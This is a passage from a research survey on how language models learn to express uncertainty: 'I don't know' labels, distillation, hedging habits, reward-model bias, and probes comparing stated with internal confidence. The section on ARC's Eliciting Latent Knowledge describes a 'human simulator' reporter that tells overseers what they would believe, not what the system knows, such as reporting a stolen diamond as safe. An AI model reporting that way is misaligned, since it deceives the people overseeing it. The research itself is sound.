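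These methods all need an answer key, but Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) did not use one in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*. They recorded the average log-probability of the tokens in a model's own answer, a form of internal confidence. They then trained the model to say "I'm not sure" to the questions with the lowest values and to give its original answer, right or wrong, to the others. They compared this with labels based on correctness, setting the threshold so that both versions answered roughly the same number of questions. The table covers three of their six models.

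| Model | Answers wrong before training | After training on correctness labels | After training on its own confidence | Questions still answered (own confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 70.7% | 40.0% | 38.5% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.5% | 14.9% | 16.4% | 38% |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.9% | 20.8% | 17.9% | 19% |

Asaria and colleagues found no statistically detectable difference between the two kinds of label on any of the six models. This does not show that the labels are equivalent. They trained each version once and tested it on 700 questions, and one of the models answered only 9% of them, or about 63. Training also greatly reduced the number of correct answers. Llama 3.1 8B answered about 55% of the questions correctly before training and about 32% afterwards.

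Still, the comparison bears on whose uncertainty a model expresses, because correctness labels tie "I'm not sure" to the chance of being right, while confidence labels tie it to the model's own state. The two produced similar behaviour because internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well on these questions, with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.86. The labels differ when a model is confidently wrong. If it is sure of the wrong year, training on its own confidence uses that year as the example to learn from, with no warning added.

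### Why fixed labels go out of date

An "I don't know" label can become wrong when further training changes what the model knows. Suppose a developer tests the lighthouse model, finds that it doesn't know the date and writes "I don't know" as the example answer. A year later, the model learns the date from the keeper's log, which is in a new batch of pretraining text. If the developer then reuses the old fine-tuning set, the example trains the model to withhold something it knows. The label was correct when it was written, and nothing in the data shows that it is out of date.

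A label that marks a question as known can also become wrong if the model later forgets the answer. Gekhman and colleagues trained one version of PaLM 2-S only on facts it didn't know. At the best stopping point, it got 95.6% of the questions in the best-known category right, but by the end of a very long run it got 55.8%. If a developer had marked those questions as known before training, about 44% of the labels would have been wrong by the end. Few developers would train for so long on such data, so this is close to a worst case.

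A set of "I don't know" labels can become outdated when a developer switches to a new model. Llama 2 70B Chat answered 57.8% of Cheng and colleagues' test questions correctly even after learning to refuse, while Llama 2 7B Chat had reliably known only 45%. If a developer reused the smaller model's labels for the larger one, at least about 13% of the questions would be labeled "I don't know" even though the larger model could answer them. The confidence scores that Asaria and colleagues use are easier to produce, but they also come from the model before fine-tuning, so they become outdated in the same way.

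Developers can test the model again and rewrite the labels, but this can take a lot of computation. Gekhman and colleagues ran their model more than 15 million times to sort their questions once. Developers can instead train the model with a scoring rule that doesn't mention particular questions, such as 2 points for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and zero for abstaining. Once the model has learned the lighthouse date, answering earns about 2 points on average instead of −0.25, and further training moves it towards answering. But the model must still attempt the question now and then, because the reward has no effect on answers it never gives. A reward model that estimates the score can also become outdated, because its knowledge stays fixed while the model being trained learns.

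### When the labeller is another model

Developers now get many of their example answers from other models, so the annotator with more information is often a larger model. The formula for imitation still applies, with *h* standing for the information that the larger model, the teacher, has and the smaller one, the student, lacks. A teacher that has learned the contents of the logs writes "It was 1926", and the student learns to answer just as firmly about lighthouses it has no information about. Schulman predicted that Alpaca, a recipe for training small models on answers from OpenAI's models, would teach the student to follow instructions but also to hallucinate more. The student also learns to copy the teacher's "I'm not sure", so the doubt in its replies reflects the limits of the teacher's knowledge.

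Cheng and colleagues tried something close to this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on "I don't know" labels built by testing two other models of the same size, Mistral 7B and Baichuan 2 7B. The total of correct answers and appropriate refusals fell, and they concluded that labels have to be specific to the model. Their figures also show how often Llama refused questions it could answer and questions it couldn't.

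| Labels built by testing | Known questions refused | Unknown questions refused | Right answers plus deserved refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B itself | 43% | 84% | 74.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 61% | 92% | 69.0% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 81% | 97% | 61.9% |

The borrowed label sets contained more "I don't know" labels than Llama's own, as Cheng and colleagues note, and this seems to explain most of the loss. Refusals rose on both known and unknown questions. With Llama's own labels, the odds of refusing an unknown question were 7.1 times the odds of refusing a known one. The ratio was 7.4 with Mistral's labels and 6.7 with Baichuan's. Random labels would have given a ratio of about one. The borrowed labels therefore made Llama more cautious but not much worse at distinguishing known from unknown questions.

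The likely reason is that much the same trivia is obscure to all three models. This weakens the case against labels from outsiders, which can teach a model roughly what it doesn't know if the outsider's gaps resemble the model's. But "I don't know" appears in these labels as often as the outsider would say it, which may be far too often or too rarely for the model.

Distillation means training a student model on a teacher model's output. In its standard form, the student learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token, so it inherits the teacher's internal uncertainty along with its words. *Distilling What Matters* (Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty, 2026) examined this with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student. The teacher's guidance improved the student by a median of 4% where the teacher was confident, but by only 0.5% where the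 teacher was uncertain. In the uncertain cases, the student was often less uncertain than the teacher before training, but the standard method still trained it to match the teacher.

Sengupta and colleagues therefore skip an update when the teacher is unusually uncertain and the student unusually confident. This somewhat improved results on tests of instruction following, code and mathematics, but those tests do little to measure whether the student hedges in the right places. The rule also risks discarding the teacher's doubt when the student most needs to learn it, since a student can be confident because it lacks the knowledge to recognize the difficulty.

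A student can also learn too little of the teacher's uncertainty. Many developers train on one sampled answer per question, because it takes less space to store than all the probabilities. If the lighthouse model were the teacher, its student might be trained only on "1924", although the teacher would usually have said 1926. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, trained small students on single answers from GPT-2 to biomedical questions and found that the students' answers varied less than the teacher's. Training on five answers per question raised the average similarity between the students' answers and the correct ones from 0.319 to 0.353.

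The narrowing is not inevitable. In a separate experiment, Cui and Pei trained 20 students on identical teacher answers, and these students varied slightly more than the teacher. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, so neither result is much evidence of the size of the effect today. The possibility matters because a student can learn its words and its internal confidence from the same teacher in different ways. It might copy the teacher's "fairly sure" from the text while its own answers, learned from single samples, hardly vary.

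### What the model knows and what a person would believe

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a more general version of this problem. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault that people can see only through cameras. The developers want a component, called a "reporter", that answers questions about the vault using what the system knows. They train it on cases where people are sure of the answer.

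Two different reporters would do equally well on those cases. One, which ARC calls the direct translator, reports what the system knows. The other, the human simulator, predicts what a person watching the cameras would believe and reports that. They give different answers only when the camera footage would mislead that person. For example, if a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the lens, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

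A model trained on people's "I don't know" labels could similarly learn to abstain either when it doesn't know the answer or when an annotator wouldn't. In ARC's problem, the training data can't distinguish the two reporters because both are right about every case in it. Here, the second rule fits the data better, though it is the wrong one. In the 90–60 example, a model that abstained exactly when it didn't know would contradict the annotators' labels on 42% of the training questions, while a model that could predict what annotators know would contradict none.

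Kang and colleagues' third version of Llama learned neither rule. The labels had no pattern, so it abstained at a flat rate. Real annotators' ignorance does have a pattern, since people know more about famous films than about minor lighthouses. A model might learn to predict what an annotator would know, and because this takes some skill, the problem could be worse in stronger models.

In another respect, the problem with "I don't know" labels is much easier than ARC's. A developer can ask the model about the lighthouse ten times, check the answers against the log and write a label that matches the model's knowledge. This method fails on the questions that concerned ARC, which nobody can check. Training on internal confidence would still be possible there because it needs no answer key. But it would teach the model to report its confidence, and a system that had itself been deceived about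 the diamond would report high confidence in a wrong answer.

### What would show that human labels are harmless

None of these experiments used labels from people who didn't know the answers. Kang and colleagues assigned theirs without regard to familiarity, while Cheng and colleagues took theirs from other models and got much milder results. The case against human labels therefore depends on how closely human ignorance matches a model's, which a fairly simple experiment could measure.

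Researchers would ask annotators to answer several thousand questions without looking anything up, and test the model on the same questions. They would then fine-tune one copy of the model on the annotators' "I don't know" labels, a second on labels that match the model's own knowledge, and a third on randomly placed labels. All three sets would contain the same number of "I don't know" labels, to avoid the confound in Cheng and colleagues' comparison.

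The researchers should compare the three copies on new questions that only the annotators or only the model can answer. The overall score would reveal little, because all three copies would agree on the many questions that both people and the model find easy. Human labels would be harmless if the copy trained on them abstained on questions only the annotators can answer, and answered those only the model can answer, as often as the copy trained on labels based on its own knowledge. Requiring a perfect score would be too strict, since Cheng and colleagues' model refused 43% of the questions it could answer even when trained on labels made for it. If the human-labelled copy did no better than the randomly labelled one, the labels would have taught it to say "I don't know" at a certain rate, but nothing about what it knows.

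The result should hold at a temperature of 1 as well as at zero, where picking the most likely token might hide badly placed labels. It should also hold for a model that knows much more than the annotators, not only for the models of 8 billion parameters or fewer that most of these studies used. Even if human labels failed this test, later reinforcement learning might correct the abstentions. To find out, researchers would train all three copies with the same reinforcement learning, using a reward that makes abstaining worthwhile, and check whether they still differed on questions where the annotators and the model know different things.

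## Whether models copy human hedging and human ideas of difficulty

Fine-tuning on annotators' "I don't know" labels could teach a model to abstain where people would. Pretraining could teach the same habit on a far larger scale, because the model learns from text whose writers hedged according to their own doubts. If a model says it isn't sure when the Skerrin Head lighthouse was electrified, it may be because people usually hedge about minor lighthouses, or because its own answers vary among four dates.

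The habit hypothesis is that models hedge in response to features of the question, such as an obscure name, a technical subject or a phrase in the prompt. The state hypothesis is that they hedge in response to something inside the model that varies with how consistently it answers or how likely it is to be right. Most questions can't separate the two, because models also tend to know less about facts that few people know. Separating them requires cases where the model and the writers of its training text know different things. Suppose a model learns the Skerrin Head date from the keeper's log and then gives it 20 times out of 20. The habit hypothesis predicts that the model will still say "I'm not sure", because the question looks as obscure as before, while the state hypothesis predicts that the hedge will disappear.

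According to *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), Japanese speakers soften claims to avoid sounding too assertive, while speakers of German, Mandarin and Hindi tend to strengthen theirs. If the habit hypothesis is right and models copy these customs, a model should hedge more in Japanese than in German even when its internal confidence is the same. To test this, researchers would have to check that internal confidence is the same, since a model may know less in one language.

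Hedging out of habit can still be useful. A model that hedges at every rare name will warn readers in roughly the right places as long as it gets rare names wrong, but the warnings would become less useful as the model learned more.

### Hedges in the training text

Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto give some early evidence for habit in *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023). They put one of 50 phrases, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I think it's", after a trivia question and had OpenAI's GPT-3 finish the sentence. On the same questions about capital cities, GPT-3 was right 14% of the time after "We realize it's" and every time after many of the other phrases. Over four sets of questions, its accuracy averaged 47% after phrases of uncertainty and 40% after phrases of certainty. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap on one of the sets, with 82% after phrases of uncertainty and 79% after phrases of certainty.

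One would expect the opposite if the models responded to the literal meaning of the phrases, since people who are certain are usually right more often. Zhou and colleagues looked for an explanation in the Pile, a public collection of pretraining text. They counted some of these phrases in its posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites.

| Phrases | Uses per million words in questions | Uses per million words in answers |
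|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure", "It must be" | 280 | 104 |
| "It could be", "Maybe it's" | 222 | 436 |

People asking for help write things like "I'm sure it's a simple error" when they don't know the answer. People who do know it often write "I think this should work for you" out of politeness. A model trained on such text may therefore associate hedges with good answers. Similarly, in a sample of 100 uses of "100%", 22 expressed uncertainty, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and only three expressed complete certainty.

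The explanation fits the results, but nobody removed these posts and retrained the model to confirm it. The experiment also tested hedges that the researchers wrote into the prompt. A model could treat someone else's "I'm certain" as a clue to what kind of text it is reading and still base its own hedges on its internal confidence.

In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) asked open models to answer a question and then state the probability that the answer was right. For each response, they searched the public training data for ten texts that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a probability. They then estimated each text's influence on the response by comparing the gradients of the two, which are the directions in which training on each would shift the model's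 weights.

The texts about the subject had more influence than the texts about confidence in only about 44% of comparisons with OLMo2 13B, compared with 59% for OLMo2 7B and 54% for the older OLMo 7B. Xia and colleagues suggest that the 13B model may be copying the way people sound certain. But the results hardly changed when they left the stated probability out of the calculation, so the method can't be used to explain why a model says 0.9 instead of 0.6. The method also finds texts by shared words, and a text about the same subject could teach a superficial habit as easily as a text about confidence could.

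If models only copied human writers, they should hedge about as often as people do in the same genre. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 150 human essays with 75 by GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models' essays had about 11 instances per 100 sentences of what Bakhshi calls performed hesitancy, such as calling a matter complex without saying what is uncertain about it, while the human essays had about six. Hedges tied to evidence were about as common in the models' essays (24 per 100 sentences) as in those by human experts (28) and non-experts (18).

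The models, unlike the human writers, were told to acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty". Bakhshi thinks these instructions probably reduced performed uncertainty, but they could just as easily have increased it. A language model also did the labelling, without a full check against human labellers. Still, if the difference is real, something after pretraining probably changed how often these models use the phrases they learned from people.

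### What preference training does to the rate

Preference training may change how models hedge. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave 284 multiple-choice questions to nine GPT, Llama 2 and Claude models that were current in 2023. When the models received no special instructions, 5% of their answers contained any phrase of certainty or uncertainty. Within the GPT-3 family, the pretrained and fine-tuned versions used more hedges than phrases of certainty, while the version trained with human feedback did the opposite.

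To find out why, Zhou and colleagues examined four public datasets of preferred and rejected answers. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected answers and 4.47% of the preferred ones. Phrases like "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95%) than in preferred ones (2.72%), so the raters favoured plain statements over expressions of either doubt or certainty. A model trained on their choices would still sound more confident, because a plain statement like "It was 1926" gives the reader no reason to doubt it.

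These differences are small, and the hedged answers may have been worse in other ways. The nine models were right 32% of the time when they hedged and 53% of the time when they expressed certainty. If the datasets were similar, raters who cared only about accuracy would also have rejected more of the hedged answers.

A fairer comparison keeps the answer the same and changes only the hedge. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did this with five reward models. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it followed "The answer is" than when it followed "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the researchers hedged the right answer and left the wrong one plain, the models' accuracy at picking the right one fell by an average of 22.6%.

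Fein and colleagues then removed from the reward models' activations a direction that separated hedged answers from plain ones. Afterward, each reward model tended to score plain answers higher on questions where it could identify the right answer, and hedged answers higher where it couldn't. So the reward models contained some information about when a hedge was appropriate, but a general bias against hedging had hidden it. The study didn't examine language models trained with these rewards, so it doesn't show how much of the bias they would learn.

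Even a strong dislike of hedging needn't affect which questions get the most hedges. Preference training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. In theory, if a hedge always costs *c* points of reward, and *β* is the strength of that penalty, the best trade-off is:

new odds of hedging = old odds × e^(−*c*/*β*)

The odds of hedging fall by the same factor on every question. Suppose a model hedged on 80% of its answers about minor lighthouses and 20% of its answers about capital cities. If training divided the odds by 16, it would hedge on 20% of the lighthouse answers and about 1.5% of the capital city answers. There would be far fewer hedges, but they would still be concentrated on the lighthouses. Raters' tastes can therefore explain why hedges are rare without explaining which questions get them.

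Preference training can also make hedges more common. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, on preferences derived from the ratings of a language model judge. Over three tests, its use of "appears to be" and similar phrases doubled, its use of "seems to be" quadrupled, and its use of "possibly" rose by only about a fifth. The researchers conclude that the model adopted the judge's style. But some of the new hedges may have been deserved, because a judge that penalises false descriptions would also favour "appears to be a dog" where the picture is unclear.

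### Offering "Unknown" as an answer

Rewording a prompt can change how often a model abstains, without any further training. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave models 1,000 logic questions, each asking whether a conclusion was true or false given some premises. An updated version covers DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, all smaller commercial models.

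The models answered 79.4% of the questions correctly when the only options were "True" and "False". When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it for 34.5% of the questions, though every question had a definite answer, and their accuracy fell to 59.5%. The word used for the third option hardly mattered, since the models chose "Triangular" and "Cerulean" nearly as often. One model's response described using "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Adding "Unknown" to four-option questions on science, medicine and other subjects made little difference.

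Ling and colleagues repeated the questions on which the models had chosen "Unknown", this time without that option. The models got about 66% right, where guessing would get 50%. Ling and colleagues conclude that the models had copied the surface pattern of abstention on questions they could answer.

Offering "Unknown" as an answer made the models more willing to abstain, but mostly on questions where they would otherwise have been guessing. If a model can solve a share *k* of the questions and guesses on the rest, it gets *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 right, which equals 66% when *k* is 32%. By this estimate, the models could solve only about a third of the questions they had declined. When they chose "True" or "False" even though "Unknown" was available, they were right about 91% of the time (59.5 out of 65.5). They also abstained more on questions that needed more steps of deduction.

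In a separate test, the models had to indicate whether they had abstained because of their own inability or because the question was objectively unanswerable. They chose the second explanation in 94.6% to 100% of cases. This may be a failure of self-knowledge, but in both datasets "Unknown" is also the official label for conclusions that the premises don't settle. A model that picks it may be giving a wrong answer about the logic, and the second explanation would be consistent with that answer. The test would be more informative with separate options for "the premises don't settle this" and "I can't work it out".

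Training may have blurred the distinction between questions that are unanswerable and questions that are too hard for the model. Among Google's open Gemma 4 models, the smaller instruction-tuned versions abstained more than the pretrained versions of the same size, although the gap largely closed in the bigger models. Ling and colleagues point out that an example answer of "unknown" looks the same for both kinds of question. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore teach a model to use one phrase for both. Annotators' abstention labels can cause a similar confusion when they reflect what the annotators don't know rather than what the model doesn't know.

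### Whose difficulty the activations contain

Raters and prompts can change how often a model expresses doubt, but it still expresses doubt more often on hard questions. These could be questions that are hard for the model or questions that people consider hard, and researchers have looked for both kinds of difficulty in models' activations.

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 variants of open models to predict problem difficulty. On American Mathematics Competitions problems, with human difficulty ratings calculated from students' results, the best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the ratings. On school arithmetic problems rated by how often other language models solved them, the best probe reached only 0.58. The two figures come from different problems, and neither concerns how often the model under study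 succeeds.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (February 2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, made a better comparison by using the same AMC problems for students and models. They measured each model's success rate by having it attempt every problem several times. Then they trained one probe to predict the students' difficulty rating and another to predict the model's success rate, using activations from just before the model began its answer. They also tried to predict both from the text of the problem alone.

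| Model | Human difficulty, from activations | Human difficulty, from wording | Own success rate, from activations | Own success rate, from wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

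A simple probe could predict how hard people find a problem much more accurately than it could predict the model's own chance of success. The gap widened when GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, reasoned for longer before answering. This matters for the habit hypothesis because a signal of difficulty for people is readily available to the model whenever it begins to write.

The result is less surprising given the wording column, where a program that uses only which words a problem contains already gets 0.72 to 0.74 for human difficulty, presumably because some topics and terms belong to harder problems. A model that represented only the topic would have much of this signal. Representing human difficulty doesn't seem to require much mathematical ability either, since a model with half a billion parameters still reached 0.82 in the 2025 study. The activations improved on the wording by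 0.15 to 0.19 for the model's own success and by 0.09 to 0.15 for human difficulty, although gains are harder to make near the top of the scale.

Noise also made the model's own success harder to predict. Lugoloobi and colleagues estimated GPT-OSS-20B's success rates from only five attempts per problem, while the human ratings came from large numbers of students. Suppose the model solves one problem 85% of the time and another 95% of the time. With five attempts at each, the easier problem would have the higher measured success rate only about 46% of the time, with ties or reversals otherwise. With 50 attempts at each, it would have the higher rate more than nine times in ten. Even a perfect probe would therefore score well below 1 for GPT-OSS-20B, especially at the high reasoning setting if the model solved most problems nearly every time.

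Noise can't explain the whole gap, because the Qwen models' own success rates still reached only 0.64 with 50 attempts per problem. But the decline from 0.58 to 0.40 is weaker evidence that longer reasoning hides a model's information about its own limits. On a different task, predicting whether the most common of five answers to a mathematics problem would be right, the simple probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 at low reasoning to 0.64 at high. A slightly more complex probe fell only from 0.79 to 0.76, so some of the information remained in a form the simple probe couldn't detect.

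There is also direct evidence that the model-specific signal contains information the human one lacks. At all three reasoning settings, a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B's own results predicted its failures on the AMC problems better than the students' ratings did. As the model reasoned for longer, the correlation between this probe's predictions and the students' ratings fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45. The probe couldn't have made those predictions if the model's activations represented only human difficulty. The activations therefore contain both kinds of difficulty, and a hedge could draw on either.

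Lugoloobi and colleagues think the length of a model's reasoning follows human difficulty, because GPT-OSS-20B wrote more on problems that students found hard. But it also wrote more on problems that it was likely to get wrong, so length could instead follow how hard a problem is for the model. To separate the two explanations, they would have to compare problems that the model solves equally often but students solve at different rates.

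### Which signal the hedge uses

Steering can show whether a model uses a signal when it writes, which a probe can't. Lugoloobi and Russell pushed the activations of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B along the human-difficulty direction while it worked on maths problems. When they pushed towards "easy", the model wrote shorter solutions, used more code and got more problems right. Pushing towards "hard" made its solutions longer and usually less accurate. The direction therefore affects what the model writes, although some of the gain came because the model no longer repeated one word until it ran out of space. They didn't measure whether pushing towards "hard" also made the model say "I'm not sure" more often, which would have tested the habit hypothesis much more directly.

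Some evidence does connect stated confidence to the model's own state. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a study from that year that found that models compute their stated confidence while generating an answer, store it close to the answer and retrieve it when asked. The stored signal also explained part of the stated confidence that token probabilities could not. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that stated confidence is a habit triggered only by the question. But the study concerns confidence given on request, and a model might produce a spontaneous "I think" in another way.

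In Zhou and colleagues' 2024 study, hedged answers were correct 32% of the time and answers expressed with certainty 53% of the time. Either hypothesis could explain this gap. A model that hedged on whatever people find hard would also show a gap, because it would get more of those questions wrong. Part of the gap may also come from combining nine models, since two of the smaller ones hedged more often than they expressed certainty and probably made more mistakes.

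Researchers could use the AMC problems to test whether a model's hedges follow human difficulty or its own. They could first take problems that the model solves in all of 50 attempts and sort them by how hard students found them. If the model hedges more on the ones students found harder, its hedges follow human difficulty, since its own chance of success hardly varies. They could then take problems that students found equally hard but that the model solves anywhere from never to always, and check whether it hedges more on those it usually fails. The same model could show both effects. None of these studies counted hedges on problems sorted this way, so they don't show whose difficulty a model's "I'm not sure" expresses, even though its activations contain information about both.

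## How well a model's words match its internal confidence

If a model's words followed its internal confidence, the lighthouse model would sound less sure of 1926 than of a date it gives 20 times out of 20. Since 2025, researchers have looked for this pattern in dozens of models and have usually found it to be weak. But they measure internal confidence in several ways, which often give different results for the same answer. The size of the gap between a model's words and its confidence therefore depends partly on the measure they choose.

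### Measurements across many models

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, gave 16 models 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets. They scored the answers with cMFG, which averages faithfulness over levels of internal confidence. To estimate internal confidence, they generated 20 more answers to each question with beam search, which keeps the most likely continuations instead of drawing at random. The share that agrees is therefore not quite comparable to the 14 in 20 in the lighthouse example.

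When the prompt didn't mention uncertainty, the models rarely hedged, and their average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Choosing the best of five simple prompts for each dataset raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62. Putting "I think" in front of every answer would score higher, at 0.66.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether each model sounded less sure on the datasets where its answers were less consistent. The correlation was statistically significant for only two of the 16 models, a pretrained Llama model and a model that had been through supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. That would fit the idea that preference training weakens the link, but a pretrained Qwen model also showed no clear correlation.

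Some of this could be due to errors by the judge model that scores the hedges. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided using a judge by asking 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models to rate their own confidence from 0 to 10. On eight tasks with fixed answer options, it compared each rating with the probability the model gave to the option it chose. Across questions, the two had an average correlation of only 0.135.

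Task averages correlated more strongly, at 0.48, largely because instruction-tuned models scored higher on both measures than pretrained ones. Among the instruction-tuned models alone, the correlation was about zero. Many of these models rated nearly every answer highly and gave nearly every chosen option a probability close to 1, so neither measure varied enough to show much of a relationship.

Neither study rules out that a model uses hedges consistently but with its own meanings. If a model always used "perhaps" when its confidence was 0.9, a reader could learn to interpret the word that way. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested for this consistency in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, using 11 datasets and 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each hedging phrase, they averaged a model's internal confidence, again estimated from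 sampled answers, across the sentences in which it used the phrase.

A translation table built this way worked fairly well on new questions from the same dataset, with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16, but the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29 on other datasets. A bigger problem was that the phrases all had similar values. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of those values was only 8% to 29% of the mean. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it was 8%, so if its phrases averaged 0.85, about two thirds of them would lie between 0.78 and 0.92.

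Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order from one dataset to another when Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases. Without it, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it held steady for one small Qwen model. So for most of these models, a reader can learn something from whether there is a hedge, but much less from whether it is "probably" or "possibly".

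### When the internal measures disagree

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared three measures of confidence in five Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters. They asked each model to state its confidence, sampled ten answers to measure how much they differed in meaning, and trained a probe to predict that disagreement from the model's activations before it answered. Across all questions, stated confidence and the probe's output had a rank correlation of 0.086.

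That figure rose to 0.83 after Ghosh and colleagues recalibrated both measures separately for each combination of model and question type. They attribute most of the 0.83 to differences between groups of questions, which makes it misleading. If both measures gave every arithmetic answer 60% and every obscure trivia answer 10%, for example, they would agree perfectly, but neither would help anyone decide which trivia answer to check.

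Ghosh and colleagues found that models' stated confidence was inconsistent across three ways of asking for it: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels such as "mostly guessing", and a decision to answer or pass. The correlation was 0.13 between the number and the label, 0.25 between the label and the decision, and −0.07 between the number and the decision. About 87% of the numbers were 90 or higher. For the decision, a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two and a pass scored zero, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated 90% or more.

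The choice of internal measure matters just as much for models that write out long reasoning. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* compares the decisiveness of each reasoning step with three measures of the model's confidence in it:

| Internal measure | Correlation with decisiveness, step by step |
|---|---|
| How concentrated the token probabilities are | 0.45 |
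| Token probabilities combined across steps, using the model's activations | 0.21 |
| Share of ten resampled continuations that agree with the step | 0.16 |

The models' words follow their internal confidence moderately well by the first measure, but hardly at all by the third. The first result may partly reflect grammar. A sentence that begins with "maybe" can continue in more ways than one that begins with "therefore", which would spread out the token probabilities even if the model always reached the same conclusion.

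The same researchers compared a Llama 3.1 8B model with a version fine-tuned on reasoning written by a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. The fine-tuned version questioned and corrected itself more in its writing. On graduate-level questions, average decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while internal confidence by the second measure rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89. The fine-tuned version had probably learned how DeepSeek-R1 expresses doubt and used that style even on steps where its internal confidence was high.

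These disagreements complicate the view that a model's expressions of doubt should reflect its own internal state. Yona and colleagues define that state by how consistently the model answers, but decisiveness tracked consistency less closely than it tracked the other measures here.

### Is the information there but unspoken?

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) argue that models have the information they need to state their confidence well but fail to use it. They studied Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each question, they sampled 50 answers and trained a probe to predict the share that were correct from the model's activations before it began to answer. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem.

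On new questions, one probe explained 55% of the variation in Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy, and another explained 85% of the variation in its stated confidence. Each probe reads a single direction in the space of activations, and the two directions are nearly perpendicular. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents how likely it is to be correct separately from how confident it says it is.

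The angle is weaker evidence than it sounds, because activations have thousands of dimensions and two random directions in such a space are almost always close to perpendicular. Two probes can also read perpendicular directions and still give correlated predictions, if activations along those directions tend to rise and fall together. To check for a shared direction they had missed, Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity. These were about as far apart as random sets, which supports their interpretation, though only for small models.

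Miao and Ungar report a stranger result when one prompt asks for both a rating and a solution. They compared average activations for high and low stated confidence, and for high and low accuracy. The resulting directions had a cosine similarity of up to +0.26 when the model only rated itself, but as low as −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem. They call this "reasoning contamination". The name doesn't fit the experiment very well, because the prompt asked for the rating first and they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, when the model had been told to reason but hadn't started.

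*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar claim with a more useful comparison. The researchers trained probes to predict whether a model's forecast of a news event would come true, and compared the probes' predictions with the probability the model stated.

| Model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, probe |
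|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

The probabilities that Eternis-Forecaster, a model its developers trained for forecasting, stated already reflected the information in its activations about which forecasts would come true, since the probe separated true forecasts from false ones no better than they did. But these probabilities were too high. When the model stated 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated 75%, it was right 44% of the time. Anyone with a record of its past forecasts could correct this with a conversion table, without examining its activations.

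The two GLM models are better examples of internal information missing from the stated probabilities, because the probes separated right forecasts from wrong ones more accurately than those probabilities did. In some cases, though, the model's reasoning had already revealed its answer or probability before the probe's input ended. Without those cases, GLM-4.5-Air's probe was still ahead, by 0.11, but the lead of GLM-4.7-Flash's probe fell from about 0.10 to about 0.06 and was no longer statistically significant.

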